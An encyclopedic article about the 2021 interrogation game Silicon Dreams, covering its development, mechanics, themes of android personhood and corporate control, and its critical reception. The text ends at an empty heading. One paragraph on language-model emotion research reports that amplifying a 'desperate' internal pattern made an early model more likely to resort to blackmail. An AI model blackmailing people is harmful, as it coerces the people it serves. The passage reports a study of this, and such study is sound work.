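# Silicon Dreams (2021), a video game about an android who interrogates androids

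## What the game is and how it came to be made

*Silicon Dreams* is a text-driven video game in which an android interrogates other androids and decides what happens to them. Clockwork Bird, then a two-person studio in Vienna, released it on 20 April 2021. The game is unrelated to the 1980s trilogy of text adventures with the same name.

The game takes place in 2065, when the robotics company Kronos makes androids, humanoid robots with artificial intelligence that are sold like any other household device. The player controls the interrogator, an android owned by Kronos whose sole purpose is to question others. Some androids are deviant, Kronos's word for those that feel, want or do something their model should not. When the company suspects an android of deviance, it recalls the android for the interrogator to question. The interrogator also questions a few humans. The player chooses what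 to ask and in what tone, watches a live display of the subject's emotions, and answers Kronos's questions about the subject in a report form, truthfully or not. The player then decides whether to release the android, send it to maintenance, which usually means a memory wipe, or decommission it, which destroys it permanently.

After each session, Kronos assesses the interrogator's work and raises or lowers its rank accordingly. A high rank brings perks, such as new interrogation methods. If the rank sinks too low, Kronos destroys the interrogator.

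Almost all of the game takes place on one screen. According to DreadXP's *Silicon Dreams Review*, the subject sits in restraints in another room. Above that picture is a close-up of the subject's eye, whose pupil widens and narrows in response to the questions. Between cases, the interrogator returns to a room that is both an office and sleeping quarters. PC Gamer's reviewer thought the lack of voice acting and the fairly simple graphics put "enormous pressure on the script".

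The game has half a dozen or so interrogations. Save or Quit's *Silicon Dreams* review put one playthrough at about four hours and advised playing at least two or three times to see other outcomes. A playthrough can also end early, as John Walker described in Buried Treasure's *Silicon Dreams* review. Walker got only about halfway on a first attempt because, after Walker openly defied Kronos, the company put the player's android in the interrogation chair and wiped its mind. The game saves only between interrogations, so players can't undo a bad question by reloading.

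The game costs $15, and sold for £12.50 in Britain at release. Steam, the biggest shop for PC games, sells it for Windows, macOS and Linux and offers a free demo. Itch.io, a shop for independent games, sells only the Windows and Linux versions. The studio, Clockwork Bird, says on the game's itch.io page that the macOS version is missing there because it had neither the time nor the money to meet Apple's rules on signing apps.

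### Blade Runner and *Papers, Please*

Nearly everyone who describes the game compares it with *Papers, Please* and *Blade Runner*, a comparison the studio invited. In its announcement, which WorthPlaying ran on 7 April 2021, the studio promised a "*Papers, Please* style bureaucratic thriller with a Blade Running soul". The launch-day notice, still on SteamDB, summed up the game with the words "tears in rain", from a dying android's speech near the end of *Blade Runner*.

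Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982) is an adaptation of Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968). Its hero, Rick Deckard, hunts down escaped artificial humans, which the novel calls androids and the film calls replicants. They look exactly like people, so Deckard relies on the Voight-Kampff test to identify them. The examiner asks questions meant to provoke an emotional response, while a machine records the subject's physical reactions, especially in the eye. An android's reactions differ from a human's. The hunters kill androids that fail the test, which they call "retiring" them.

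Clockwork Bird kept the machine from Dick's novel but changed its purpose. For most of the game, nobody doubts that the subject is an android; the PC Gamer reviewer mentions only one point where the player has to work out whether someone is human. Kronos wants to know whether the android's feelings stay within what its model allows. This nearly reverses the test in the novel, where a weak response exposes an android because androids lack empathy. An android in the game can get into trouble for feeling too much. The examiner is now also an android, like most of its subjects, and has the same owner.

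*Silicon Dreams* takes its office setting from *Papers, Please*, which Lucas Pope made on his own and released in 2013. In that game, the player is an immigration inspector at the border of a fictional authoritarian state and checks travellers' documents against rules that keep changing. The inspector earns money for each traveller he processes, loses some of it for repeated mistakes, and has to feed his family and heat their home with the rest. He can let through a desperate person with the wrong papers, but his family may go without heat as a result. *Silicon Dreams* has the same structure, but the player files a report instead of stamping a passport, and the interrogator's own survival is at stake rather than a wage.

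*Silicon Dreams* differs from *Papers, Please* in its treatment of the characters across the desk. TheGamer (2021) pointed out that Pope's travellers are a largely faceless crowd, whereas the interrogator learns as much as it can about an android before destroying it. Walker, who half apologised for calling the game "*Blade Runner* meets *Papers, Please*", found the interrogations much more involved than Pope's paperwork. The *Silicon Dreams* episode of the podcast Tales from the Backlog notes that the interrogator never leaves the rooms where it works and sleeps, so the player hears only second-hand about the revolt brewing in the city.

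### Patton, Adams and *Spinnortality*

James Patton, who goes by Jamie, is a Briton living in Vienna who began making games as a hobby. Before raising money for *Spinnortality*, he had made *Masques and Murder*, which GamesBeat's *Spinnortality shows how a megacorp CEO takes over the world* describes as a Renaissance-themed simulator of dating and vengeance. *Spinnortality* was a bigger project, a turn-based game in which the player runs a megacorporation and tries to take over the world through data collection, bribery and control of the media. Patton wrote in *Spinnortality is out now* that he had worked on it on and off for three years. A Kickstarter crowdfunding campaign raised more than $16,000 against a goal of $10,000, according to Shacknews' *Cyberpunk management sim Spinnortality launches next month*, and Patton also applied for a grant to finish the game. It came out on 1 February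 2019, and the income let him go full-time and pay a second person.

He wanted that person to be Danny Adams, an American in Austria who had started out designing tabletop story games. They had met at a games conference in Vienna, where Adams was hosting very short role-playing games. Adams told gamer_152, in *Clockwork Bird, Creator of Silicon Dreams*, that they first spoke in character, as mighty witches drawing spells on their arms in marker. For the next few years they were friends who talked about games. Building a small side project in Twine, a free tool for writing interactive text stories, then persuaded them to team up.

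Patton and Adams teamed up in late 2019, when both were, in Patton's words, "a bit wet behind the ears." Patton had launched one commercial success and thought he had been lucky. Adams had just finished a game design course and had never launched anything. They learned how to run a production, including tracking their hours, while making *Silicon Dreams*.

### "Who gets to be human?"

Patton told Drake in *The Big Indie interviews* that the idea for the game came from seeing *Blade Runner 2049*, the 2017 sequel to *Blade Runner*, for the first time and then watching a Film Joy video essay about it. He was struck that the film is about an android and an AI hologram, neither of whom has human rights, trying to live a life that means something to them in a world that is hostile at every turn. The film's android hunts other androids for the police and knows that he is one himself. The interrogator's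 position in *Silicon Dreams* is much closer to his than to that of Deckard, the original film's protagonist.

This led to what Patton calls the emotional pillar of the game, the question "Who gets to be human?" Patton was thinking of living people who have human rights on paper but not in practice. The Voight-Kampff test presupposes a different question, who *is* human, which a good enough machine could answer. Who gets to be human depends on who has the power to grant or refuse the status, so it makes sense that the game gives its emotion-reading machine to a company with a product line to protect.

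Patton also names two less obvious influences: *Last Week Tonight*, the American satirical news programme, for its attention to how people get by from day to day, and *The Good Place*, a comedy series about moral philosophy. *The Good Place* interested him in moral relativism, which he loosely defines as doing the best you can in your circumstances. Philosophers use the term differently, but his definition describes the interrogator's predicament well enough. Adams could not name a particular book that influenced him, but he drew on news about corporate power.

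### From a globe to one chair

During development, Patton explained in the Game Developer article *Telescopic to microscopic* why the partners did not make another game about running the world. His reasons were mostly things that had bothered him about *Spinnortality*.

That game's main picture was a globe that changed colour as the player took over countries. He wrote that in early versions this felt like "making figures go up" rather than conquest. He first added news articles that popped up after big events, which made the world seem to respond. But the headlines left out the effects on individuals, such as a patient facing riskier treatment after a continent was forced to deregulate genetic experiments. So he added messages from people hurt by the player's decisions to the emails that the player already received each turn. Players couldn't skip them, because every email required a decision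 before the turn could end. A few of the senders came back later to criticise or congratulate the player, and some of their stories led to separate endings.

Patton thought this made the game richer but never quite worked. *Spinnortality* rewards ruthlessness, so he was trying to make players feel bad for playing it as he had designed it. For the next game, he wanted to show the same kind of society from the bottom, through one person at a time. *Silicon Dreams* replaces the globe with a television screen with somebody on it. The implied message, in Patton's words, is "Whatever you may think of them, this one single person deserves your attention."

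The change of scale does not solve the old problem by itself. Patton acknowledges that a player can still reduce a subject to a set of emotional levels to raise and lower, just as a *Spinnortality* player could reduce the world to numbers. His answer was to tie the two sides of the game together. The facts that Kronos wants come out only in conversation, and some come out only when the subject is in a particular mood. Even a player who cares only about the report therefore has to find out what frightens or pleases the android, and can then choose how to use that knowledge. Patton compared this to swindlestones, a dice game he had always found interesting in the *Sorcery!* series by the British studio Inkle. The opponent chats during play and eventually says something intriguing, and the player may have to keep betting long enough to lose in order to hear the rest.

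He did not think every subject had to deserve sympathy, and he compared the interrogations to the right to a fair trial, which a defendant has whatever the crime. He also thought people need to understand the systems that govern them as well as each other, so he did not think the close view was better than the distant one.

### Writers, looks and prize money

The article ended with a request to back *Silicon Dreams* on Kickstarter. A public demo with the first three androids was available in 2020, and the depth of its dialogue impressed Save or Quit's reviewer.

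Patton doubts that any of the characters changed hugely during writing, but Adams says they all did, over several rounds, and that they had to. The two began with rough outlines, and each character needed replies to fit every approach a player might take, because almost any piece of information can be reached in several ways. Patton's own examples rather support Adams. Atter, a doctor, became more sympathetic in one rewrite. JH-422, a nurse android, was going to be irredeemable, to show that suffering violence does not make an android good, but half an hour alone with him was unpleasant to play and hard to write, so they softened him.

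An outside writer drafted two more characters: the Hunter, an android who catches deviants, and, if Patton remembers correctly, a virtual-reality blogger whom the studio called the Vrogger. Most of their scenes were playable, but Patton thought the characters were closer to sketches than finished people, and both needed a fair amount of work to fit in with the rest of the cast.

The visuals were harder to get right than the script. Patton says the game "looked terrible" for most of its development. He and Adams redid the visuals repeatedly, and around the fourth time he realised the project was in danger of growing beyond what they could afford. About three months before release they won a prize, which Patton does not name, and the judges asked them to spend the money on an artist. They did, and changed the game's overall look. Anyone who tried the demo in 2020 therefore saw an earlier version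 of the visuals.

Patton also learned about presentation from pitching contests. His slides had been plain white PowerPoint pages with a few arrows and screenshots until he saw what other developers brought. *Silicon Dreams* took third place in one of these contests, the Big Indie Pitch, where developers have five minutes to pitch to a panel of press and publishers. When Drake asked him afterwards what he would tell a beginner, he advised scrapping any project that is too big for its budget or at risk of growing, and he gave *Silicon Dreams* as an example of that risk.

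## How an interrogation works and what counts as an emotion

Every session starts from a list of what Kronos wants to know for its report. Finger Guns' *Silicon Dreams Review* gives some typical questions, most of them about feelings: whether the model can feel sadness and joy at the same time, what the android feels towards its owner, whether it likes Kronos and, for a human subject, whether the person has broken a law.

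An android's response depends on a question's wording as well as its topic. Patton said in Game Developer that "You're broken" gets an entirely different response from "I worry you're broken. Is there anything I can do?" One question often unlocks others, while a careless reply can close some off. Save or Quit's reviewer advised planning whether to be kind, harsh or manipulative, because it is hard to change tone later.

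The emotion readout is a wheel with slices for joy, sadness, anger, disgust, surprise and fear. When a line of dialogue triggers one of these emotions, its slice flashes and the wheel adjusts. A transcript records the emotional change next to each line, so the player can scroll back to find which question frightened the subject. In practice the player relies on the subject's words and the wheel, since the rest of the equipment mostly adds atmosphere. The review site The Binary Messiah (2021) called the close-up of the eye "just for show" and complained that the camera never gets near enough for the player to read a face. Indie Game Reviewer's *Silicon Dreams by James Patton & Clockwork Bird* also found that the eye and the camera view did little.

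### Getting a straight answer

Patton explained to Drake how emotions control what a subject will admit. The player asks an android, "Do you enjoy your work?" and it replies, "Sure, I guess". A popup says that the android is holding back and might be more truthful if it were angrier. The player brings up topics that annoy the android until it gets angrier, then repeats the question. With luck, the android now answers, "Ugh, fine! I hate my work!"

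Patton wrote that a happy subject may refuse to discuss a tragic past because it doesn't want to make itself sad, and that a frightened one may let something slip. In all these cases the subject knows the answer from the start, and its mood only determines whether it reveals the answer. By contrast, a person in a rage may claim to hate a job that he would defend the next morning. It isn't obvious which is his real opinion, but the game treats an angry subject's answer as the true one.

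Trust also affects what a subject will say, but the player can't see its level. Some subjects stop talking if the interrogator is aggressive, but Finger Guns' reviewer found that friendliness emboldened some androids to keep secrets. The Binary Messiah's reviewer learned to raise topics in an order that built trust before getting to the reason for the interrogation, and said that this worked only some of the time.

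Walker considered trust one of the game's weaknesses. When a subject is in the wrong mood, the popup gives the player something to try, but trust shows only in the dialogue, where it tends to appear without warning. A character would declare, "You and me are the same, I feel like I can trust you", and later repeat the line word for word, which ruined the illusion.

A player who can't talk a subject into the right mood can use the chair's restraints instead. According to Finger Guns, subjects start the session sitting freely, and locking the restraints scares them but breaks any trust they had in the interrogator. The Binary Messiah's reviewer sometimes used the restraints as a last resort, to provoke fear or anger after choosing the wrong questions. PC Gamer's reviewer needed a subject to be frightened to get a truthful answer to an important question. The reviewer locked the shackles with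 some self-loathing, watched the surprised subject become distressed, and opened them as soon as the answer came.

Players with a high enough rank get a subtler tool, a device that induces an emotion of their choice. The Binary Messiah's reviewer got it on reaching 60 points out of 100 with Kronos. It works slowly, adding to the chosen emotion after each question. A subject in locked restraints has a real reason to be afraid, but the interrogator can use the device to make an android angry just in the hope that it slips up and reveals secrets. Induced anger also shows little about whether the android would have become angry by itself. One player on Backloggd, a site where people log and review games, got only one extra tool despite a high rank and didn't think it was much use.

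### Lying to Kronos

When the player has heard enough, they give a verdict and complete a report. The verdicts available for humans differ from those for androids. The interrogator can let a human go or pass them on to another part of the company.

A truthful report can get an android killed. Patton gives the example of a report question, "Can this android feel anger?", which comes with a note that this model does not support anger. If the android lost its temper during the session, truthfully answering yes raises the interrogator's rank and most likely leads to the android's destruction. The player can save it by answering no.

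Kronos may discover the interrogator's lie. Indie Game Reviewer's critic noted that players learn right away that Kronos logs and scans the whole conversation. Patton said the company checks only some of the answers, and that the interrogator's rank drops after it catches enough lies. Save or Quit's reviewer found that Kronos could also learn the truth from another source.

A more careful way to protect a subject is to avoid pressing it on dangerous topics, so the player can plead ignorance when Kronos asks about them. But more detailed reports score higher, according to Gamereactor's *Silicon Dreams* review. Kronos also sometimes tells the interrogator to exaggerate in the report to protect the company's interests.

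Gamereactor's reviewer couldn't work out how Kronos scored interrogations. Kronos called out some lies immediately and never noticed others, and some of the report questions were so unclear that the reviewer had to guess. After enough bad guesses, the reviewer's own android was decommissioned. A Backloggd player complained instead that they could often lie about an answer they had just heard without any consequence, which left the interrogations without tension.

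Occasional checks like those Patton described could produce both experiences. Not knowing which lies Kronos will check suits a story about working under surveillance, but it makes it hard for players to learn from their mistakes.

The contradiction that Walker ran into is harder to defend. Before one interrogation, the player learns that threatening a man's family will be an effective way to manipulate him. Afterwards, Kronos severely penalizes the player for breaking its rule against such threats. Walker found this confusing, though it could be read as satire of a company that wants results without responsibility for the methods. The game also forced Walker a few too many times into questions and replies that didn't fit the approach Walker had chosen.

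Walker forgave these problems because early decisions have significant effects much later and a subject's answers depend on its emotional state, which made some flaws and contradictions, Walker thought, inevitable and "more than worth it". This is a better excuse for a repeated line of dialogue, which probably comes from an untested combination of dialogue paths, than for the problem with the family threat, which a player encounters just by following the advice.

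### The case of ALEx

The first interrogation doubles as the tutorial, according to DreadXP's review. Its subject is ALEx, an android who trains new interrogators. She was one of the first truly sentient artificial intelligences, possibly the first, and lived in a London museum until Kronos acquired her to teach interrogator models about deviants. During the training, the player receives a message that ALEx doesn't know about. Kronos suspects that she is deviant herself, and the player has to find out whether she is.

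According to the list of questions, ALEx should not be able to feel joy and sadness at the same time, and if she does, her emotion processors are misfiring. When the conversation turns to the museum, the readout shows both. She is happy to remember her time there and very sad that Kronos took her away. In a human, this would be ordinary homesickness. The two emotions depend on each other, because she would have little reason to miss a place where she had been unhappy.

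As the questioning goes on, the player learns that ALEx quietly resents Kronos for removing her from the museum, though she denies it. When the player catches her in a lie, she is surprised that she *can* lie. For a moment the interrogator, who can see the wheel, seems to know her better than she does. Her surprise makes her hard to see as a schemer, but it also makes her a poor witness. If she didn't know she could lie, she may be wrong about other things she can do or feel, even when she is sincere.

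DreadXP's reviewer played "a good company bot" and recommended decommissioning ALEx in the report, but had not expected to have to carry it out. The player has to flip each of the switches that shut down her systems while she begs. Save or Quit's reviewer also said that working the killing device by hand made a decommissioning feel like the player's own responsibility. TheGamer's reviewer instead released the android in the first case just because she asked, and got a low rating for it.

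### What an android shows, feels and may feel

Kronos's questions mix up three things: whether an android shows an emotion, in its words or on the readout; whether it feels the emotion; and whether its model is permitted to have it. In Patton's example, "Can this android feel anger?" is about feeling, while the note about what the model supports is about permission. The evidence for the answer is what the android has shown.

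In *Silicon Dreams*, a subject can hide a feeling in what it says, but the readout still shows it. The game therefore treats showing an emotion on the wheel and feeling it as the same thing. The only remaining difference is between what androids feel and what Kronos permits them to feel. Outside the game, an actor can show grief without feeling it, and a polite employee can hide their fury. Whether they feel these emotions doesn't depend on an employer's approval.

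Each android model has its own emotion caps, which define what Kronos permits, and some models should lack certain emotions altogether. Finger Guns' reviewer explained that androids get only the emotions that make them most efficient in their role, while Gamereactor's reviewer said the caps are there for control. Save or Quit gives the example of a household servant, which should not be capable of great anger because it could then endanger its owner.

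A cap on an emotion is therefore a product specification, like the top speed of an electric scooter. Exceeding it is a defect whatever the reason, even if a servant becomes furious because its owner hits it. The safety argument for caps is serious, since few people would want a strong, bad-tempered machine in the house. But the danger lies in what an angry android might do, and the question on the form is whether it can feel anger.

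Androids keep exceeding their caps, and Kronos would have little need for interrogators if the hardware prevented this. A cap is therefore a rule about what an android *may* feel, worded as a technical description of what it *can* feel. The rule that catches ALEx forbids a combination of feelings rather than limiting how strongly she feels any one of them.

The interrogations rely on a readout that the player can believe. It names the emotion and shows how strong it is. Patton called it "a kind of elaborate lie detector", but a real lie detector records physical signs such as pulse, breathing and sweat, and the examiner has to guess what caused them. For the readout to be reliable, the game has to assume that androids have emotions, that six categories are enough to describe them, and that the machine detects the emotion itself and not just an outward sign. There is no slice for shame, boredom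 or love. On the game's itch.io page, the studio promises real-time monitoring of "interviewees' emotions" without distinguishing humans from androids, which suggests that the same six categories apply to both.

The puzzles depend on this reliability. If the wheel could be wrong, a player who angered an android and still got an evasive answer couldn't tell whether the approach or the reading was at fault. The reliability also matters morally, because it makes it hard to justify throwing ALEx's switches by claiming she is only pretending to be afraid. The drawback is that the player seldom has a reason to doubt that androids have feelings, and can go straight to deciding what to do about them. A stubborn player could still object that the wheel tracks a state in the machine that works like fear but that nobody feels.

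Research on language models, the systems behind chatbots, has not yet resolved a similar objection. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal patterns for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. The patterns affect behaviour. In one test, strengthening "desperate" made an early version of the model more likely to resort to blackmail. But the patterns represent whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that moment, whether it belongs to the user, the chatbot or a character in a story. An attempt to read a speaker's lasting emotional state, including hidden emotions, worked on the researchers' own dialogues but not on ordinary documents. The researchers stress that the patterns do not imply any subjective experience. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues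 that the method can't distinguish an emotion from the situations that usually go with it. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) found that current tests don't adequately separate states that work like pleasant or unpleasant feelings from preferences or role-play.

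## The androids' claim to rights and the company that owns them

After ALEx, the player interrogates androids with ordinary jobs, sometimes for very mild behaviour. DreadXP's reviewer mentions one who watches films and sings while he cleans. The player can have him destroyed, or can tell him that his habits look suspicious to his owner and advise him to tone them down and grow in private. The advice is kind, but he can keep his inner life only as long as nobody notices it.

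Another android has an owner with impossible standards. According to TheGamer, it cut corners and altered its efficiency reports, and now counts as a malfunctioning unit. Kronos has some reason to recall a machine that misreports its output, since people may rely on the figures, but no repair will help it meet an impossible target. To save this android, the player may have to send a false report to a demanding superior, as the android did.

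The writers first meant JH-422, the nurse, to be irredeemable. He is probably also the caretaker in TheGamer's review, whose owner is frightened by how attached he has grown. Kronos has a better case here than with the singing cleaner, since someone who needs care at home can't easily get away from the carer.

When Patton told gamer_152 why the writers softened JH-422, he called the character "this horrible human being". That may have been a slip, but it makes sense, because a faulty appliance can injure someone without being horrible. Anyone who blames JH-422 for his conduct is treating him as somebody who could have behaved better, so a nasty android can support the case for personhood as well as a nice one can. In one outcome, listed as an achievement on the games database RAWG, the player helps JH-422 find a replacement to look after his owner, the patient.

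The humans interrogated include people Kronos suspects of helping androids. Walker came across plastic surgeons who alter androids' features and therapists who help them with emotional changes. Atter, the doctor, was supposed to be unpleasant, but Patton wanted him to have reasons for it and problems that players could recognise, without excusing what he does. Humans sit in the same chair and face the same wheel, but because of their legal position the interrogator can't send them for a memory wipe or to the scrapheap, however badly they have behaved.

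### The hunter who must be guilty

DreadXP's reviewer found that the Hunter, who catches deviants for Kronos, was loyal and followed the rules strictly. During the session, head office told the interrogator to decommission him immediately and justify it in the report. A player who obeys has to lie on Kronos's behalf, whereas other cases tempt the player to lie to the company. The reviewer obeyed to protect the interrogator.

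While the reviewer filled in the form, the Hunter said he knew he would be decommissioned. The reviewer could have told him that his destruction was in line with his commitment to the company, but said nothing, and the Hunter justified it himself. He reasoned that Kronos decommissions only deviants, so he must be one, and he was fine with that. Once the reviewer started flipping the switches, the Hunter changed his mind and insisted that he was innocent.

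The argument is valid, but the player knows from the message that its first premise is false. The Hunter can't check the premise, and he has a strong motive to believe it, because if Kronos destroys androids that have done nothing wrong, he has presumably helped. He may have protested at the end because he was too afraid to hold to the argument, or because he realised that he knew more about his own conduct than Kronos did.

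### Persons or faulty goods

Gamereactor's reviewer described the dispute as a choice between seeing androids as sentient beings with a right to freedom and seeing them as advanced technology that people may own and throw away. The best argument for the first view starts from how the androids' feelings fit with their reasons, not from their human faces. ALEx misses the museum because she was happy there. The Hunter draws a conclusion about himself from a general rule and then rejects it. These androids keep secrets, make mistakes about themselves and care what happens to them next. If the emotion readout is right, they also feel things. People would mention most of these traits if asked why it is wrong to kill a human.

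Kronos's own conduct also counts against it. The company questions androids, warns them and promises them better rooms, which would make no sense with an appliance. Kronos could correctly reply that rewards also work on dogs, but that comparison is awkward for a company that scraps its products. In many countries, people can own a dog and still go to prison for torturing it. Gamereactor's two options leave out this middle position, in which a being has an owner but also some protection from them.

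Kronos's strongest argument is that it is responsible for the machines it sells. It has sold a household a powerful machine and promised how it will behave. If an android carer feels rage that its designers had ruled out, nobody knows what else has changed, and Kronos would be negligent to ignore it. Kronos can also argue that an android's pleas are weak evidence of feeling, since a company that can build a charming servant can presumably build one that begs convincingly. Patton describes androids to Drake in similar terms, as luxury devices that "say they have feelings".

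Kronos's trust in the readout weakens the point about pleas. The company can't easily accept the wheel as proof of forbidden anger and then dismiss it when it shows fear. Its only consistent reply would be that a state that works like anger is dangerous whether or not anyone feels it, while a state that works like fear matters morally only if someone does. No reading on the wheel could refute that. But Kronos would still be destroying androids without knowing whether they feel fear, which calls for more caution than the company shows.

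The safety argument supports recalling a suspect android, examining it and perhaps keeping it away from vulnerable people, but it doesn't justify destroying a cleaner for singing. The case for destroying the Hunter is even weaker, since Kronos decided to get rid of him first and then had to ask for a justification.

The law seems to offer little help. Players earn an achievement listed on RAWG, "No legal precedent", for releasing a subject named Bernard through the main exit. The title suggests that no court has dealt with a case like his.

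### Memory wipes and short lives

Out of sympathy, PC Gamer's reviewer chose maintenance for one android, which looks like the humane compromise, but Kronos destroyed him anyway. The reviewer also describes ordering a wipe mainly to avoid being scrapped, and still regretted it while writing the review.

Whether a wipe is merciful depends on what survives it. The body does, and presumably so do the skills the owner paid for. On the theory of personal identity usually traced to John Locke, a person extends only as far back as their memory, so the wiped android would be somebody new in the same body. A wipe would end ALEx's homesickness by erasing the memory of the museum. But people generally regard a man who loses all his memories in an accident as the same man, and a wipe is better than destruction because it leaves the android a future. It is still a poor treatment, because the android doesn't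 want it and the aim is to get a product working again.

The studio seems to have seen that maintenance resembles death. Players who recommend it for an android called RO-334 receive the achievement "Tears in rain", the *Blade Runner* phrase for memories that disappear when their owner dies. The player may also have little time to decide. A patch note on SteamDB mentions a timer in RO-334's case and a correction to a line that wrongly gave the time as 15 minutes.

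Kronos also builds androids to wear out, and therefore die, earlier than necessary so that it can sell replacements. Patton told gamer_152 that the company builds some planned obsolescence into its products and keeps releasing new models.

Kronos might argue that it couldn't afford to make androids without repeat sales, so the alternative to a short life was never existing. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, the difficulty of saying how a decision harms someone who wouldn't exist without it. Even if the argument excuses building an android with a short life, it doesn't excuse refusing to repair the android once it exists. Repair is possible in at least one case, since RAWG lists an achievement, "Product life-cycle extension", for an outcome in which DS-916 receives beneficial repairs.

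The actions of PC Gamer's reviewer also led to the opposite of a wipe, in which one android kept his personality but had much less time to live. The reviewer thought they would remember this bittersweet story longest, and smiled on later learning the reason for it. The reaction makes sense if what matters to an android is surviving as itself.

### How Kronos keeps control

Kronos controls its androids first through the specification, which sets in advance what they may feel. It then relies on rewards, and afterwards it logs the interrogator's conversations and checks them for lies. DreadXP's reviewer saw the interrogator move from a dank room to a corner office above the neon city. The promotion gives the interrogator a better view, but it still can't go outside. The Binary Messiah's reviewer felt torn between the promise of private quarters and the end-of-day news stories about the android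 revolt.

Pleasing Kronos takes more than obeying the rules. Walker noticed that a player who acts like a true believer can easily displease the company, because it cares so much about what the public thinks. The Binary Messiah's reviewer also attributed the company's anger over released deviants to concern for its image. So an android that embarrasses Kronos may be in as much danger as one that threatens its owner.

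Kronos leaves much of the control of androids to other androids. ALEx trains interrogators, the Hunter brings in deviants, and the interrogator decides what happens to them. All three can be interrogated themselves. On its itch.io page, the studio describes the player's task as rooting out deviants "among your own kind". The arrangement saves Kronos labour and gives androids a good reason not to confide in each other.

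A good interrogator has to understand what its subjects feel. Finger Guns' reviewer wondered whether an interrogator that makes its own empathetic decisions is therefore deviant. If so, the job Kronos created tends to make interrogators deviant, which is the fault they are supposed to detect in other androids.

### The interrogator in the chair

An interrogator that loses Kronos's confidence must undergo questioning itself. This happened to The Binary Messiah's reviewer because they refused to choose between the company and a rogue android who contacts the interrogator and wants a revolution. The reviewer's score kept falling, and staying neutral during the questioning led to a bad ending. PC Gamer's reviewer faced a similar interrogation, felt on edge throughout, and was allowed to continue.

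On the first playthrough, Walker tried to help androids without Kronos noticing, got into trouble once, and made more and more compromises to avoid a second time. Eventually Walker openly disobeyed and ended up in the chair, being interrogated. With a memory wipe plainly coming, Walker used the last replies partly to vent and partly to persuade the new interrogator to join the fight. The interrogator now held Walker's old position and had the same choice about whether to listen. The credits then rolled, and Walker thought it was the perfect ending.

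Walker then started again as a devoted servant of Kronos. The earlier chapters went entirely differently, and this time the story continued to the end of the game's content. Walker found the ending "far less morally satisfying", but still interesting.

A player who obeys sees more of the game, and their interrogator lives longer. Patton disliked how *Spinnortality* rewarded ruthless players and then tried to make them feel bad about it, and *Silicon Dreams* still partly has this problem, though a player who loses can come away with the better story. But Walker admitted to filling in some of the story with imagination, and a player whose interrogator dies because of a few bad guesses on a form probably won't feel like a martyr.

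PC Gamer's reviewer had mixed feelings about their first ending, which didn't follow smoothly from their final actions. Bugs may explain some such cases, since patch notes on SteamDB list a fix for scenes that led to the wrong epilogue texts. The same patch stopped the game from deleting a save on completion, so players can go back and read what became of everyone.

### Apple, Amazon and the allegory

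Kronos began by making prosthetics and working with relief organisations. It then bought university projects to improve its AI, and once it could combine good AI with artificial limbs, it had no reason to keep employing people. When a competitor's android sold well, Kronos released its own and tried to put one in every home. Patton told gamer_152 that Apple was the main model for this rise, because it had succeeded in several eras and cornered several markets. He was firm that Kronos did good only while it was profitable, and was never a nice company that lost its way.

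Adams drew more on Amazon, particularly on stories about warehouse workers who urinated in bottles to keep up with their quotas. He wanted to look at what happens when the product is a person, or when a company doesn't see its workers as people. An android is both product and worker, so the two companies combine easily in Kronos. The android with the altered efficiency reports is in a similar position to the warehouse workers.

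Patton also had in mind people who have rights only on paper. He gave Drake the examples of LGBTQ people in some conservative parts of the United States, trans people who can't get healthcare in Britain, homeless people, refugees, people of colour, and working-class people stuck in jobs that "suck the life out of them".

Drake had brought up *Detroit: Become Human*, a 2018 game by the French studio Quantic Dream. It also has deviant androids and an android who hunts them. Another android leads a protest movement, which can be peaceful or violent, and much of the story borrows from the American struggle against anti-black racism. Finger Guns' reviewer thought *Silicon Dreams* handled these themes better. They saw parallels with slavery and inequality but were glad there were no shoehorned Martin Luther King quotes and no "thinly veiled trauma exploitation".

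That seems fair as a comment on the imagery, since *Silicon Dreams* uses no famous slogans and keeps to complaints about owners, targets and worn-out parts. But the reviewer also called the androids' struggle original and fictional, and Patton's list shows that he was thinking about real struggles. He borrowed the situation of having other people decide whether one counts as human, without recreating the historical scenes.

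The parallel is still imperfect. Refugees have legal rights that aren't always honoured, whereas the androids don't seem to have any. More importantly, nobody can reasonably doubt that refugees have feelings. An allegory in which androids stand for refugees has to assume that androids have feelings too, so it can't also be an argument that they do. If the allegory instead leaves the androids' feelings in doubt, it risks making the humanity of real people seem doubtful as well.

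A story based on warehouse work is therefore very weak evidence about machines, though it is better evidence about companies. A firm that profits from treating its workers as equipment is a bad judge of whether they are equipment, and this would be true of Kronos even if its androids felt nothing. The comparison with labour is also limited, because Kronos could try to build an android that loves its quota, while Amazon didn't decide what its workers would want. The Hunter comes close to being such an android, since he accepts his own destruction out of loyalty until it begins. If he had stayed content to the end, the case against Kronos would have been harder to make, and a story about an exhausted human worker wouldn't have helped much.

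## How the game was received, from launch to 2026

*Silicon Dreams* got good reviews from the start but sold badly at first. TheGamer gave it four out of five on 16 April 2021, four days before release, and Softpedia gave it 8.5 out of 10 on launch day. Two days later, Finger Guns gave it 8 out of 10 and GameOnAUS recommended it without a score. KeenGamer gave it 8.5 out of 10 on 29 April. These dates come from *Silicon Dreams Reviews*, a page on the review aggregator OpenCritic. Patton told Drake that launch week was rough and that sales were "pretty bad" until the games site Kotaku ran a review.

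John Walker originally wrote the review for Buried Treasure, a site that looks for excellent games nobody else is covering, and ended by hoping that the rest of the press would soon make it obsolete. In May, Kotaku republished it almost word for word as *Silicon Dreams Is Blade Runner Meets Papers, Please*. The game was therefore rescued by a larger readership rather than a change in critical opinion. On 5 May, PC Gamer gave it 89 out of 100, the game's highest score on OpenCritic. Patton credited Kotaku by name and then larger outlets in general, so it is hard to say how much each review helped.

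Patton gave Drake no sales figures. For comparison, *Spinnortality* sold about 7,000 copies on Steam in its first week, according to PC Games Insider's *Solo-developed cyberpunk sim Spinnortality earned $90,000 in its first month*. Patton thought another strategy or management game would have been easier to sell than an experimental story, but that *Silicon Dreams* was worth the trouble. He also said the studio could not keep surviving on the hope that such games would sell.

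The game averages 85 on OpenCritic, where five out of six critics (83%) recommend it. The 85 covers only the outlets that the site classes as top critics; all five numerical scores together average just under 84. The game is also in the 93rd percentile of everything OpenCritic has scored, but it has so few reviews that one more lukewarm one would have lowered its average by several points.

A MAZE. / Berlin, an international festival of games and playful media, listed Silicon Dreams in 2021, apparently without giving it a prize. The game also came third at the Big Indie Pitch.

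### What critics liked

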